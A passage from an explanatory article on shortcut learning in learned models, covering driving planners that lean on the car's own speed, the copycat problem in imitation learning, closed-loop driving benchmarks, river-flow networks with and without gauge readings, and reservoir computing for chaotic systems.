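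The "perception only" rows show how easily a test can withhold too little. UniAD's official version receives the car's motion in its perception stage, although it looks like a planner that works from images because its planning stage has no ego status. Removing the motion input from perception raised the error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres. This input had attracted little attention because it hardly affects perception itself. A standard score for detecting objects was 41.6 with it and 41.3 without it. Pfungst had the same problem when he used smaller blinders that did not fully block the horse's view.

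### Blank cameras and false speeds

Li and colleagues also tested VAD, without retraining it, with every camera image replaced by a blank one. Its scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. They describe the planning as "largely unaffected", which is fair for distance but too generous for safety, because the share of plans with a collision over the full three seconds rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from roughly 34 to 62 of the 5,119 test samples.

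The study's appendix includes a control in which VAD was trained without ego status. Blanking the cameras then raised its error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres and its collision rate to 7.63%. So VAD can learn to plan from images, but it learns to do without them when the car's speed is available.

Next, Li and colleagues kept the camera images unchanged and falsified the speed. With the speed set to zero, VAD planned to stay almost where it was, and its error rose to 6.16 metres. The error was 3.19 metres at half the true speed and 3.20 metres at one and a half times the true speed. Both are about half the error at zero, as expected if the planned distance is proportional to the speed reading. The images still showed the road going by, but they corrected almost none of the error. At a false speed of 100 m/s, the error was 208 metres.

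This is strong evidence that VAD relies on the speed reading, but weaker evidence that it has learned nothing about the scene. The reading was always right in training, so nothing taught the model to check it against the images.

### Straight roads and kerbs

Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of the nuScenes data as driving straight, where the right plan in steady traffic is usually to carry on. The average score is therefore a poor measure of how a planner performs when a driver would need to look. When they trained a simple planner of their own to recognise the road map as well, its collision rate in turns, which make up 13% of the test set, fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Straight driving outweighed this improvement, and the overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%.

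They also proposed measuring the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, which the usual scores leave out, and this changes the ranking. The network without a camera beats UniAD on distance and ties with it on ordinary collisions, but its plans cross the edge nearly twice as often (2.93% against 1.59%). Driving straight on, which did respectably on distance, crosses the edge in 8.62% of cases.

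Optimising a planner for one measure can worsen another. UniAD's last step bends the planned path away from other vehicles, which reduces collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%. It also raises kerb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it takes no account of where the road ends. The kerb measure is also flawed, because a car that stays put hits no kerbs. VAD with its speed set to zero scored 1.23%, one of the best kerb results in the study.

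### The copycat problem

Training a planner on recordings of a driver is a form of *imitation learning*. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions, to output what the driver did in the same situation. For more than 15 years, researchers have reported that giving the policy several past images can make it drive worse, even though the extra images should help by showing what a single image cannot, such as how fast other cars are moving or what a passing lorry has just hidden.

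Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this failure the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and explained it with a car at a traffic light. The expert brakes while the light is red and accelerates when it turns green. At ten images a second, a 30-second wait produces 300 examples of braking. A policy that repeats the previous action gets all of these right and makes one mistake, when the light changes. It matches the expert again one step later because the previous action in the recording is the expert's. When the policy controls the car, the previous action is its own, so it keeps braking and the car never moves.

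They say the problem arises only when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from what it observes. The second condition is easy to meet even when past actions aren't an input, because two successive images show how far the view has shifted, and hence whether the car was moving or turning. A single image doesn't show this, so a policy that sees only the current image can't copy past actions.

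The copycat problem is a special case of *causal confusion*. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine introduced that term in 2019 for cases where a policy relies on something that accompanies an expert's actions but does not cause them.

A later study, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, works out when training will favour copying. Call the moments at which copying fails changepoints, let ε be their share of the recording, and count the error as 1 at each changepoint and 0 elsewhere. The average error of copying is then ε. The policy that would drive best also has some error E on the recording, because the expert is inconsistent, images are hard to interpret, and driving well is not the same as matching every action. Training prefers copying whenever

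E > ε

This becomes more likely as changepoints get rarer and the images get harder. The researchers admit that the argument is a sketch, since a third policy might beat both. But it explains why a larger test set of recordings would not reveal the problem, because copying has a low error on new recordings too.

### Better predictions, worse behaviour

The 2020 study tested the idea on six simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a walking humanoid. The policies received joint positions from the current and previous moments but no velocities. To measure copying, Wen and colleagues let each policy control its body, then trained a separate network to predict the policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert.

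The remedy adds a second network that predicts the previous action from the policy's internal features, and training rewards the policy for making those predictions fail. The next action really does resemble the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The second network therefore receives the next action as an input too, and the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide.

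For the hopper, this raised the policy's prediction error on held-out recordings about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095. Yet its average reward rose from 293 to 683, so choosing the policy with the lower error would have meant choosing the one that performed worse. A further constraint on how much information the features could carry raised the average reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780.

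Adversarial training of this kind worked poorly on images. The 2021 study instead trained a small network that only copies, found the moments when it failed, and gave those moments more weight in training. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), Chuang, Yang and colleagues trained one part of the policy to predict the change from the last action to the next, much as Laperre and colleagues did with the Dst index. They gave its features to a second part whose only other input is the current image. In dense traffic in the simulator CARLA, the policy completed 52 of 100 test drives, compared with 34 for ordinary cloning with past images. When the researchers drove the car by adding the first part's predicted changes to the previous action, it completed none.

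Chuang and colleagues also tested what happens when the history is frozen. They picked moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, then replaced all the past images with copies of the current one. The ordinary policy now chose to stop in 40.9% of cases, compared with 23.0% with extra weight on changepoints and 16.2% with their own method.

They count each of these stops as an error because nothing in the current image had changed, and most of them probably were errors. But frozen images also make the car ahead look stationary, and stopping behind a stationary car is correct, so some of the 40.9% may come from a policy that responded reasonably to the false history it was given.

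### Speed is something a driver needs

A driver does have to know how fast the car is going. The same image of a junction calls for hard braking at 15 m/s and none at 3 m/s. Velocity is part of a car's state, just as it is part of a pendulum's, so a planner without it may fail for lack of information even if its driving rule is perfect. Li and colleagues accept this and say they do not oppose the use of ego status.

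The arithmetic of the test supports the reply. Without ego status, VAD had an error of 1.25 metres, exactly what misjudging the car's speed by 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, would produce. So that error alone doesn't show that VAD plans badly, because it could plan well but misjudge the speed from the images by that amount.

The clearest experiment is by Wen and colleagues (2021), who varied both inputs in the CARLA simulator. The figures are the percentage of 100 test drives in dense traffic that the policy completed.

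| What the policy receives | With speed | Without speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current image | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Current image and six past images | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| The same, with extra weight on changepoints | 43.4 | 36.8 |

Past images seem to hurt the policy when it also receives the car's speed, although the three training runs behind the 42.7 varied a lot. Without the speed, the performance of the policy with one image collapses, while that of the policy with past images drops much less. Past images therefore both carry information about the state and provide a shortcut, and which effect dominates depends on what else the policy receives. Wen and colleagues conclude that the car's speed is most of the useful information in the past images in this simulator, where the recorded traffic was light.

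The reply is less convincing for acceleration. A car's velocity limits where it can be in three seconds, whatever the driver wants. Its acceleration mostly reflects how the driver is using the pedals, so it is close to a copy of the previous action. When Zhai and colleagues added acceleration to AD-MLP's inputs, the error halved, from 0.97 to 0.49 metres, even though the past positions already gave a rough idea of the speed. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, a planner that receives the acceleration can brake too without any information about the pedestrian.

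*Driving on Memory* (2026) found cases like this in NAVSIM, a newer benchmark that also uses recorded drives. A planner without cameras often avoided a collision because its initial ego status already contained a braking signal. Planners could achieve most of the performance on NAVSIM's first version using ego status and static information, without seeing current traffic. A plain network given ego status scored 66.4. With its cameras removed, a stronger design came close to some camera-based planners and lost points mainly by making less progress along the route.

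### Letting the planner drive

In a *closed-loop* evaluation, a simulator carries out the planner's output, which affects the next observation. Errors can build up, and the planner's earlier decisions determine the car's speed. If the planner stops the car and then keeps copying its current speed, the car stays stopped.

NAVSIM lies between the two kinds of test. Its first version simulates the car for four seconds along a single planned path while the other vehicles follow their recorded routes. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the planner cannot revise its path during the simulation. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports that the second version adds a stage with synthetic continuations in which traffic reacts to the car.

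Bench2Drive, a fully closed-loop benchmark, runs 220 short routes in CARLA. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives its driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence and averaged over all routes. A car that finishes but hits another vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The success rate counts only routes without an offence.

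AD-MLP has a driving score of 18.05 on Bench2Drive and a success rate of zero, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). That paper's own planner scores 86.97 and succeeds on 72% of routes. In another study, VAD scores 44.35 and succeeds on 17%, although AD-MLP had narrowly beaten it in the open-loop test on nuScenes. The open-loop result therefore did not show how much better VAD drives. Even the best of these scores should be treated with some caution, because the routes are only about 150 metres long, each contains a single dangerous situation, and the planners trained in the same towns where they are tested.

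Closed-loop tests also differ in how the other traffic behaves. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilds real traffic scenes in a simulator, where the planner controls its own car and all other road users follow their recorded paths, whatever the planner does. *DriveE2E* describes this as the simplest form of the test and says that other road users should ideally react. If the planner brakes where the human driver did not, its car may be hit from behind by one that would have stopped in real traffic.

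Open-loop error is not useless for comparing planners that do use their cameras. *MAPLE* (2026) lists both kinds of score for several planners on Bench2Drive:

| Planner | Open-loop error over 2 seconds (m) | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiP-AD | 0.69 | 86.8 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 62.4 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 64.2 |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 | 59.9 |
| TCP-traj without distillation | 1.96 | 49.3 |

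Ranking the planners by error and by driving score gives orders that differ by a single swap. The sizes of the gaps agree less well, since ThinkTwice's error is close to HiP-AD's but its driving score is close to TCP-traj's. Five planners are also too few to settle much, and a recording can't show some differences between planners. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, compared two planners with nearly equal driving scores and found that one got further along the route while the other committed fewer offences. A replay would have hidden the difference in distance, because both planners would have travelled exactly as far as the recorded car.

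### False speeds in a closed loop

A planner might rely on ego status only because open-loop tests reward it. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) repeated the false-speed test in closed loop. They compared VAD with their own planner, AdaptiveAD, which makes one plan from the scene without ego status and another with it, then learns how to combine the two.

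| Speed reading | VAD's driving score | AdaptiveAD's driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Half the true speed | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| One and a half times the true speed | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| Zero | 14.63 | 19.91 |

Both planners drive well when the speed reading is 50% too low, but badly when it is 50% too high. The open-loop test did not show this difference, and VAD's errors there were about the same size in both cases. These errors have different consequences on the road, presumably because a planner that overestimates its speed drives too fast.

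Tang and colleagues conclude that their design, AdaptiveAD, greatly reduces the reliance on ego status. It does help on nuScenes, but in closed loop, setting the speed reading to zero lowers the scores of VAD and AdaptiveAD by almost the same amount, 29.7 and 29.6 points. AdaptiveAD still performs better than VAD at every speed reading.

### Training on the planner's own mistakes

Changing how a planner trains may matter more than changing which inputs it gets. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small network by having it drive in a simulator. The network receives a map and a list of road users instead of camera images. At each step, it is rewarded for matching the human driver's speed and for being close to where the driver was at that moment. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements. If the network drifts off course during training, it has to get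 back on course, which it never has to do in behavioural cloning.

On nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from real drives, the network scored 90.38 with replayed traffic and 86.51 with traffic that reacts. The same network trained by behavioural cloning scored 53.64 and 32.36.

Ego status helped DriveMLP, which drives during training, but hurt planners trained by open-loop imitation. Canevaro and colleagues also cite Diffusion Planner, an open-loop imitator that lost nearly ten points when its developers added ego status. The copycat explanation predicts this difference. In a recording, the car's motion reveals what the expert has just decided. When the network drives during training, the motion reveals only what the network has decided, so copying it doesn't help, and the speed is useful only as information about the car. If this explanation is right, the problem is the training data,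 and removing the speed is the wrong fix.

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept one second of true history and changed the destination, so that the same past could lead to a left turn, a right turn or a straight road. An imitation planner reached the goal in 51% of the 3,888 original scenes and 21% of the 9,096 scenes with added destinations.

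Much of that drop comes from the planner not knowing its destination, rather than from copying. It proposes six paths and normally follows the most likely one, so it could hardly have reached the new destinations. Zhou and colleagues recognise that the comparison is unfair, and when they let the planner follow whichever path ended nearest the goal, it reached 31%. Adding reinforcement learning, in which the planner learns from rewards for its own driving, raised this to 50%. The new planner rarely got stuck, but more of its drives ended in a collision (22%, up from 16%) or off the road (27%, up from 9%).

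### Robots that have to remember

In much of robotics, the usual way to avoid the copycat problem is to leave out past observations. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies act on the current observation alone because adding past ones often makes them worse. Many benchmark tasks don't require memory, so they don't reveal the drawback of ignoring the past.

Other tasks do need information about the past. A robot that must put a cup back in the drawer it came from cannot tell from the current image which drawer that was. A speedometer can't help, because the missing information is a past event. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) makes the general point that purely reactive policies fail when the current view leaves out part of the state. According to *Workspace Models* (2026), supplying the entire past creates another problem,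 because long histories contain many accidental patterns and robot data are usually too scarce for a policy to learn which ones to ignore.

Blocking the previous action, as the driving methods do, would not remove all of these patterns. *BPP* notes that a policy can learn to rely on irrelevant regularities in a long sequence even when past actions are not involved. It therefore gives the policy only a few past frames, chosen for their meaning in the task. For the cup, one old frame of the open drawer would be enough, and it would contain very little information about the robot arm's most recent motion.

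## River-flow models without recent gauge readings

Many learned river-flow models never receive gauge readings as input. Some rivers have no gauge, and others rely on people who collect readings by hand or on sensors that break down. These models normally start cold, so experiments test the effect of giving them recent readings.

### A year of weather in, one day of flow out

The usual network is an LSTM, the same type that Laperre and colleagues used for the Dst index. To predict one day's flow, it goes through the weather of the past 365 days in order and updates a set of numbers called memory cells after each day. For one cell c, the update is

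c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

The network computes new content, g, from the day's weather and its own internal output of the day before. The share of g that enters the cell is i, and the share of the old content that stays is f. Both shares lie between 0 and 1 and can change every day. If f is always 0.95 and i · g equals the day's rain, the cell behaves exactly like the leaking bucket. The network's structure doesn't force it to conserve water, so training has to find such values.

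In *Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations*, Nearing, Klotz and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on 531 United States river basins together. Each network had 128 memory cells and received three sets of weather data, along with static information about each basin's soil, vegetation, terrain and climate. They trained the networks on data from 1999 to 2008 and tested them on data from 1989 to 1999. Their main score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is the same as R².

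### Adding yesterday's flow

Nearing and colleagues compared two ways of using the gauge. *Autoregression* adds the previous day's measured flow as an input and trains the network with it. *Data assimilation* needs no new training. It compares the trained weather-only network's predictions for the last five days with the gauge readings, then adjusts the contents of the memory cells at the start of those days until the predictions fit better. It uses the same calculation as training, but changes the cells' contents instead of the network's weights.

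| Median over 531 basins | Weather only | Autoregression | Autoregression, trained with gaps | Data assimilation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R² | 0.796 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.862 |
| Flow peaks missed | 35% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| Timing error of peaks (days) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Without any gauge readings, the network explains about 80% of the variance in the median basin. Data assimilation closes about four fifths of the gap to autoregression, although it changes only the network's estimate of the state and not its rule. Most of what the gauge adds therefore looks like a correction to the state. This isn't proof, because adjusting the state can also hide a faulty rule for a few days.

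Gauge readings also lead to late predictions, as in the Dst forecasts. Networks given the readings miss fewer peaks, but Nearing and colleagues explain that the extra peaks are predicted late because the network detects them only after the river has begun to rise. They describe the timing as improved, although their table shows larger timing errors with the readings than without them.

Recent gauge readings help less when the weather data are better. In 2020, Dapeng Feng and colleagues found a larger gain from autoregression, from 0.714 to 0.852. Nearing and colleagues attributed the difference to their own stronger weather-only network, which, unlike the earlier one, used several weather data sets. Gauge readings may therefore help partly by reflecting rain that the weather data missed.

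### When readings go missing

An ordinary LSTM can't run if one of its inputs is missing. Nearing and colleagues filled each gap with the network's own prediction for that day and added an input marking whether the value was measured or predicted. They also hid half of the readings during training, in random gaps. A gap began with probability 0.2 on any day without one, and an open gap ended with the same daily probability, so gaps lasted five days on average.

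Training with gaps lowered R² by only 0.007 when all readings were available in the test, and it improved accuracy when readings were missing. The network trained on complete readings lost accuracy as readings were removed and could do worse than the weather-only network. The one trained with gaps did worse than the weather-only network only when about 90% of the readings were missing. With every reading hidden, all the versions scored close to the weather-only network, so training with the gauge had not stopped them from learning how weather becomes flow. The driving planner VAD, which failed when given a false speed, had no flag to mark the reading as unreliable.

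Nearing and colleagues also tested the autoregressive network in basins it had never trained on, supplying yesterday's flow during the test. It generally did better there than the weather-only network did in its own training basins. They conclude that the autoregressive network learned a general relationship between past flow, weather and present flow. That may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it, because copying yesterday's flow also needs no training in a basin and would carry over to any river whose flow changes slowly. The comparison didn't include a copied forecast, so it doesn't show how much of the network's success copying could explain.

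### Snow that a flow gauge does not measure

The snow in a river basin, like the bucket's storage, can be worked out from past weather without a gauge. Adding snow to the bucket model shows how much the results depend on the length of the weather record.

Suppose that precipitation on freezing days adds to a snow store, and that on warmer days 4 mm of snow melts for every degree above zero and runs into the bucket. A winter of 120 freezing days with 2.5 mm of precipitation a day leaves 300 mm of water in the snow. A dry spring at 5 °C then melts 20 mm a day, so the snow is gone in 15 days. Two models use these exact rules and receive the spring temperatures but no gauge readings. One also receives the weather of the past year, while the other receives only that of the past 30 days.

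| Weather record | Snow the model can account for | Melt lasts | Predicted flow after 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past year | 300 mm | 15 days | 10.7 mm a day |
| Past 30 days | 75 mm | 4 days | 2.0 mm a day |

The second model's rule is correct, but its forecast is too low by a factor of five. The model lacks the state because 225 mm of the snow fell before its record began.

A gauge reading from the last day of winter wouldn't help. After 120 days without inflow, the bucket holds 0.2% of the water it held in autumn, so the river is almost dry whether the hills carry 300 mm of snow or none. For this river, a cold start with a year of weather gives a perfect forecast, but a warm start with a month of weather and the latest reading fails.

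A trained network does something similar. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM with only ten memory cells on a basin where 56% of the precipitation falls in freezing weather. They calculated how strongly each past day's weather influenced each prediction. In late summer, the influence reached back less than 10 to 20 days. It lengthened through the winter and stayed at 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, reaching back to about the first snow.

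The value of one cell also rose and fell with the amount of snow. Precipitation near or below freezing raised the value, and sunshine lowered it. Kratzert and colleagues claim only that the trends agree, because they had no snow measurements and compared the cell with estimates from an established hydrological model. The network had an R² of 0.76 on later years of the same river.

Few studies vary the length of the weather record. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) varied it for an LSTM and for a network that includes attention, which lets the network draw directly on any past day. The network with attention made better use of long records, apparently by comparing the same season in different years.

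A model can reconstruct a river's state without memory cells. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) divides the past 365 days of weather into 91 four-day blocks and combines them using attention. It also receives a seven-day weather forecast and static information, but no measured flow. On 1,033 gauges, mostly in North America, it reached a median R² of 0.594. An LSTM that Ozer and colleagues trained on the same data reached 0.537, and published forecasts from Google's LSTM reached 0.555, although the uncertainty ranges of RiverFormer and Google's model overlap. These scores are lower than Nearing and colleagues' 0.796, but the task is harder because it covers rivers on five continents and requires predictions up to a week ahead.

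### Rivers with no record at all

RiverFormer was trained on earlier years of the same rivers it was tested on. A stricter test uses *ungauged* basins, whose flow data the model has never received, even in training. The model then has to work out the basin's state and, from static information alone, how the basin turns rain into flow. In practice, researchers run this test on gauged basins left out of the training data.

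*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) split 480 stations from an international archive into two halves, trained a model on each half, and tested it on the other. The median R² was 0.545, but the mean was only 0.202 because R² has no lower limit and the predictions were very poor at some stations. Someone who needs a forecast for one ungauged river can't tell in advance whether the predictions will be that poor there.

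*Basin2Vec* (Talha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the static information. Its network learns a compact description of each basin from climate and terrain, without any flow data. On unseen basins, the paper reports 3.5 times the median performance of the strongest alternatives. This ratio depends heavily on how poor the alternatives are, since 0.70 against 0.20 and 0.07 against 0.02 both give 3.5.

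Models also do worse outside the region they were trained on. Dubey, Ghosh and Bhatia (2025) trained separate LSTM-based models for 18 regions of the United States in *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages*. The median R² was 0.88 within the training region and 0.44 in the others, where a quarter of the scores were below zero. A single model trained on all the regions reached 0.62.

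### Changing the precipitation

A model can score well without recent flow readings and still have learned the wrong rule, because weather data also contain shortcuts. Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021), in *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, found one such shortcut in an LSTM for the Ishikari River in northern Japan. The network received a year of daily precipitation and temperature and had an R² of 0.80 on the test years.

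They first gave the model an ordinary cycle of temperatures and no precipitation. Although there was no snow to melt, the model still predicted a spring flood that peaked at 558 cubic metres per second, about half the usual 1,100. In this basin, spring warmth always comes after a snowy winter, so temperature alone is a good predictor of the flood.

They then added the same amount of precipitation to each of the 160 days of the cold season and measured how much more water flowed out over the year.

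| Precipitation (mm a day) | Water added (km³) | Extra flow (km³) | Share that reached the river |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 2.08 | 0.35 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 4.16 | 1.12 | 27% |
| 3.0 | 6.24 | 2.43 | 39% |
| 4.0 | 8.32 | 2.67 | 32% |
| 5.1 | 10.40 | 2.83 | 27% |

In the real basin, annual flow is about 87% of precipitation. The spring peak even fell slightly when precipitation rose from 3 to 4 mm a day, although both amounts are within the range of observed winters.

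With 3 mm a day, close to the winter average, the network predicted a peak of 1,185 cubic metres per second, which is about right. The total is realistic under familiar conditions, but much of it comes from the network's response to warmth, so the prediction changes too little when only the snow changes. An ordinary test score can't reveal this, because snow and warmth arrive together every year.

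The experiment has limits, which Yokoo and colleagues partly acknowledge. It used one basin and one trained network. The training data also contained nothing close to a year without precipitation, or with none outside winter, so the network had no chance to learn what should happen in such a year.

One possible remedy is to train on many basins, where warm springs follow snowy winters in some and dry winters in others, but the evidence for it is mixed. Sungwook Wi and Scott Steinschneider found in 2022 and 2024 that wider training made the responses of LSTMs more realistic, while Peter Reichert and colleagues saw no such improvement in 2024. In their study, even the direction of the response to a changed climate could depend on the training set and the network's settings.

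### Storms on an invented basin

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, turned this kind of experiment into 37 tests. Most run a model on an artificial basin with artificial weather, and many change one input and compare the two runs. To show why a good score isn't enough, they fitted two simple models to the same flow record. The model that conserved water had an R² of 0.97, while one that left 15% of its water unaccounted for still reached 0.93.

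They also tested the released weights of an LSTM from the model family used for Google's global flood forecasts. This model predicts only flow, so only 11 of the tests applied, and it failed six of them.

One of the tests the network passed checks whether its predictions account for how wet a basin already is. When the same 60 mm storm fell on a wet basin and a dry one, the network predicted 16.4 mm more runoff from the wet one. It had no gauge reading, so it must have inferred the wetness from earlier weather. Ten of the 28 models given this test failed it.

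The network did badly with extreme rain. When Li and colleagues enlarged the biggest storm up to tenfold, the network predicted that only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain would reach the river, although the soil could hold no more than 320 mm in total. A simple bucket model that conserves water sent between 56% and 100% of the added rain to the river. The design of LSTMs may contribute to the network's error. A function squeezes the content of each memory cell into the range from −1 to 1 before the cell passes it on, so a standard LSTM can't predict flow above a certain limit.

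The network also predicted a steady flow of 0.3 mm a day through two years without rain. But Li and colleagues note that they can't always tell whether a prediction like this reflects a violation of physical law or just unfamiliar conditions. They had to derive some of the network's usual weather inputs from others and use average values for part of the basin's description. A model trained on real rivers might respond better when tested on one.

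Building the conservation of water into a network does not stop it from sending water to the wrong place or at the wrong time. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, use a network made of a water store whose gates divide its contents between river flow, evaporation and what stays behind. Their best versions came close to an LSTM's accuracy on 15 basins. HydroTuring includes five training stages of a related network. All five balanced their water to within 0.001%, but four failed the test with the wet and dry basins, and one predicted less runoff from the wet basin.

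### Testing on a warmer climate

Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, used real climate change instead of invented weather to test models. They trained the models on data from 1960 to 1990 for 918 basins in and around the Alps, then tested them on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023. They compared an LSTM; HBV, a conventional model made of connected buckets; and a hybrid in which a neural network sets HBV's parameters.

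| | Median R² | Change in R² in the warmer period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

The LSTM lost the most accuracy but was still the most accurate of the three models. It also overstated the effect of the change in climate, predicting a fall in mean flow of 8.5% to 12.6%, while the measured flow fell by 4.6% to 9.4%. The hybrid and HBV came close to the measured change. All three models lost more accuracy in basins dominated by snow, and by similar amounts.

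The LSTM in HydroTuring made the opposite error, responding too weakly to 3 °C of warming. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks, one of them on an artificial basin. But neither network had learned the right size of response, which matters more for planning decades ahead than an R² advantage of a few hundredths. Bohl and colleagues recommend hybrids for such planning.

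### Floods that start on dry ground

Models that map flood depth across a landscape sometimes start while the land is still dry. Kazadi, Doss-Gollin and Silva (2024), in *Pluvial Flood Emulation with Hydraulics-informed Message Passing*, trained networks to imitate a physical flood simulator for nine areas around Houston and seven historical storms. The networks received the terrain and rainfall and predicted water depth in five-minute steps, using their own previous map as input each time. Training used only 9 of the 63 combinations of area and storm, and another 3 were used to choose settings.

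A test that starts from dry ground withholds almost nothing about the initial state, because the model is given the correct depth, zero, everywhere. This makes it a less severe cold start than it appears. Copying still fails, since a model that repeated the starting depths would predict dry ground forever.

Kazadi and colleagues also started the networks from the simulator's true depths at the tenth step, so the networks had a correct map of a flood already under way. The table shows R² after 40 steps.

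| Method | From dry ground | From a true flood map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ComGNN, their own network | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.749 | 0.801 |
| U-Net | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| MeshGraphNet | 0.714 | 0.688 |
| Depth rises in proportion to rain | 0.659 | 0.686 |

A true map helped ConvLSTM but not ComGNN, which moves water between neighbouring cells according to the slope of the water's surface. Small differences mean little, because every method had larger errors in metres in the second set of runs, which suggests that those runs covered deeper water. The last row is a rule with one adjustable number and no knowledge of where water flows. It still reached 0.659, which means that much of each score reflects only that more rain makes deeper water. With both a new area and a new storm, ComGNN's R² fell from 0.83 after 20 steps to 0.58 after 40.

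### Late and missing weather data

Weather data can also be late or missing, in which case a model lacks forcing (the weather inputs that drive river flow) rather than recent gauge readings. Dubey and colleagues tested a model under such conditions, having built it as a fast substitute for GloFAS, a global flood forecasting system. The model always received a year of past weather. One version also received a weather forecast for the coming days, and another did not. As in Nearing and colleagues' networks, flags marked which inputs were missing.

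They scored predictions of flow peaks by F1, which combines the share of real peaks that were predicted with the share of predicted peaks that were real. Without a forecast, the median F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the United States, from 0.61 to 0.52 in HYSETS, a North American data set, and from 0.55 to 0.46 in India. Versions without near-term weather also declined faster after the fifth day, losing 15% to 20% of their first-day skill.

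Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because future rain is unknown. For the bucket, the highest achievable R² falls from 0.90 on the first day to 0.60 on the fifth and 0.36 on the tenth. Dubey and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to the state that their model builds from past weather, and the bucket behaves the same way.

The reported R² values are harder to interpret because the median for the American basins with complete weather data is 0.65 in one place and about 0.8 in another. The median without a forecast is also 0.65. In India, the median was 0.13 with a forecast and 0.16 without, so better weather information made no visible difference there.

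Dams are a likely reason. The Indian basins are about one-sixth the size of those in HYSETS but have twice as many reservoirs on average. The amount of water behind a dam is part of the river's state, but it depends on when operators open the gates, which rain and temperature records don't show. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) faced the same problem in southern Africa and gave an LSTM the daily water level of a dam as an additional input.

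## Chaotic systems forecast from little or no history

Small errors in the state of a *chaotic* system grow exponentially, whereas an error in a river model's state fades, just as excess water drains out of the leaking bucket. The *Lyapunov time* is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. If a forecaster misjudges the starting state by a thousandth of the system's range, the error becomes as large as the range itself after about seven Lyapunov times (ln 1000 ≈ 6.9), even if the forecaster's rule is perfect.

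### A pendulum over three magnets

The magnetic pendulum is an iron bob that hangs above three identical magnets at the corners of a triangle. Once released, the bob swings erratically among the magnets, loses energy to air friction and comes to rest pointing at one of them. Each resting position is an *attractor*, an end state that nearby motions approach. The starting points that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*. The basins are solid patches close to the magnets, but further out they are so finely interleaved that a slightly different starting point can lead to a different magnet.

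The bob's acceleration in the x direction is

x″ = −ω²x − a·x′ + Σ (xᵢ − x)/Dᵢ³

The first term pulls the bob back to the centre, and the second is friction. The sum adds the pull of the three magnets, where xᵢ is the position of magnet i and Dᵢ its distance from the bob. The equation for y has the same form.

The state therefore consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. A bob released from rest has zero velocity, so its release point gives a forecaster the full starting state, just as dry ground does for the flood models. With the exact rule, the forecaster would need no history.

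### Reservoir computing and its warm-up

Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, tested whether reservoir computers could predict where the bob comes to rest. A *reservoir computer* is a network with random internal connections that never change. Training adjusts only the output layer. At each step, the network updates a list of internal numbers, r, from their previous values and the latest input, u:

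r(t+1) = (1 − α) · r(t) + α · tanh(A · r(t) + B · u(t) + b)

x(t) = W · r(t)

A, B and b are random, α controls how quickly r changes, and W is the output layer. Training takes little computation because fitting W is a form of linear regression.

The network forecasts by rollout, but r usually starts at zero and must reach suitable values before the forecast begins. Researchers therefore first feed the network true history for a period called the *warm-up*. During this period, the influence of the starting values fades, and r comes to depend only on the inputs.

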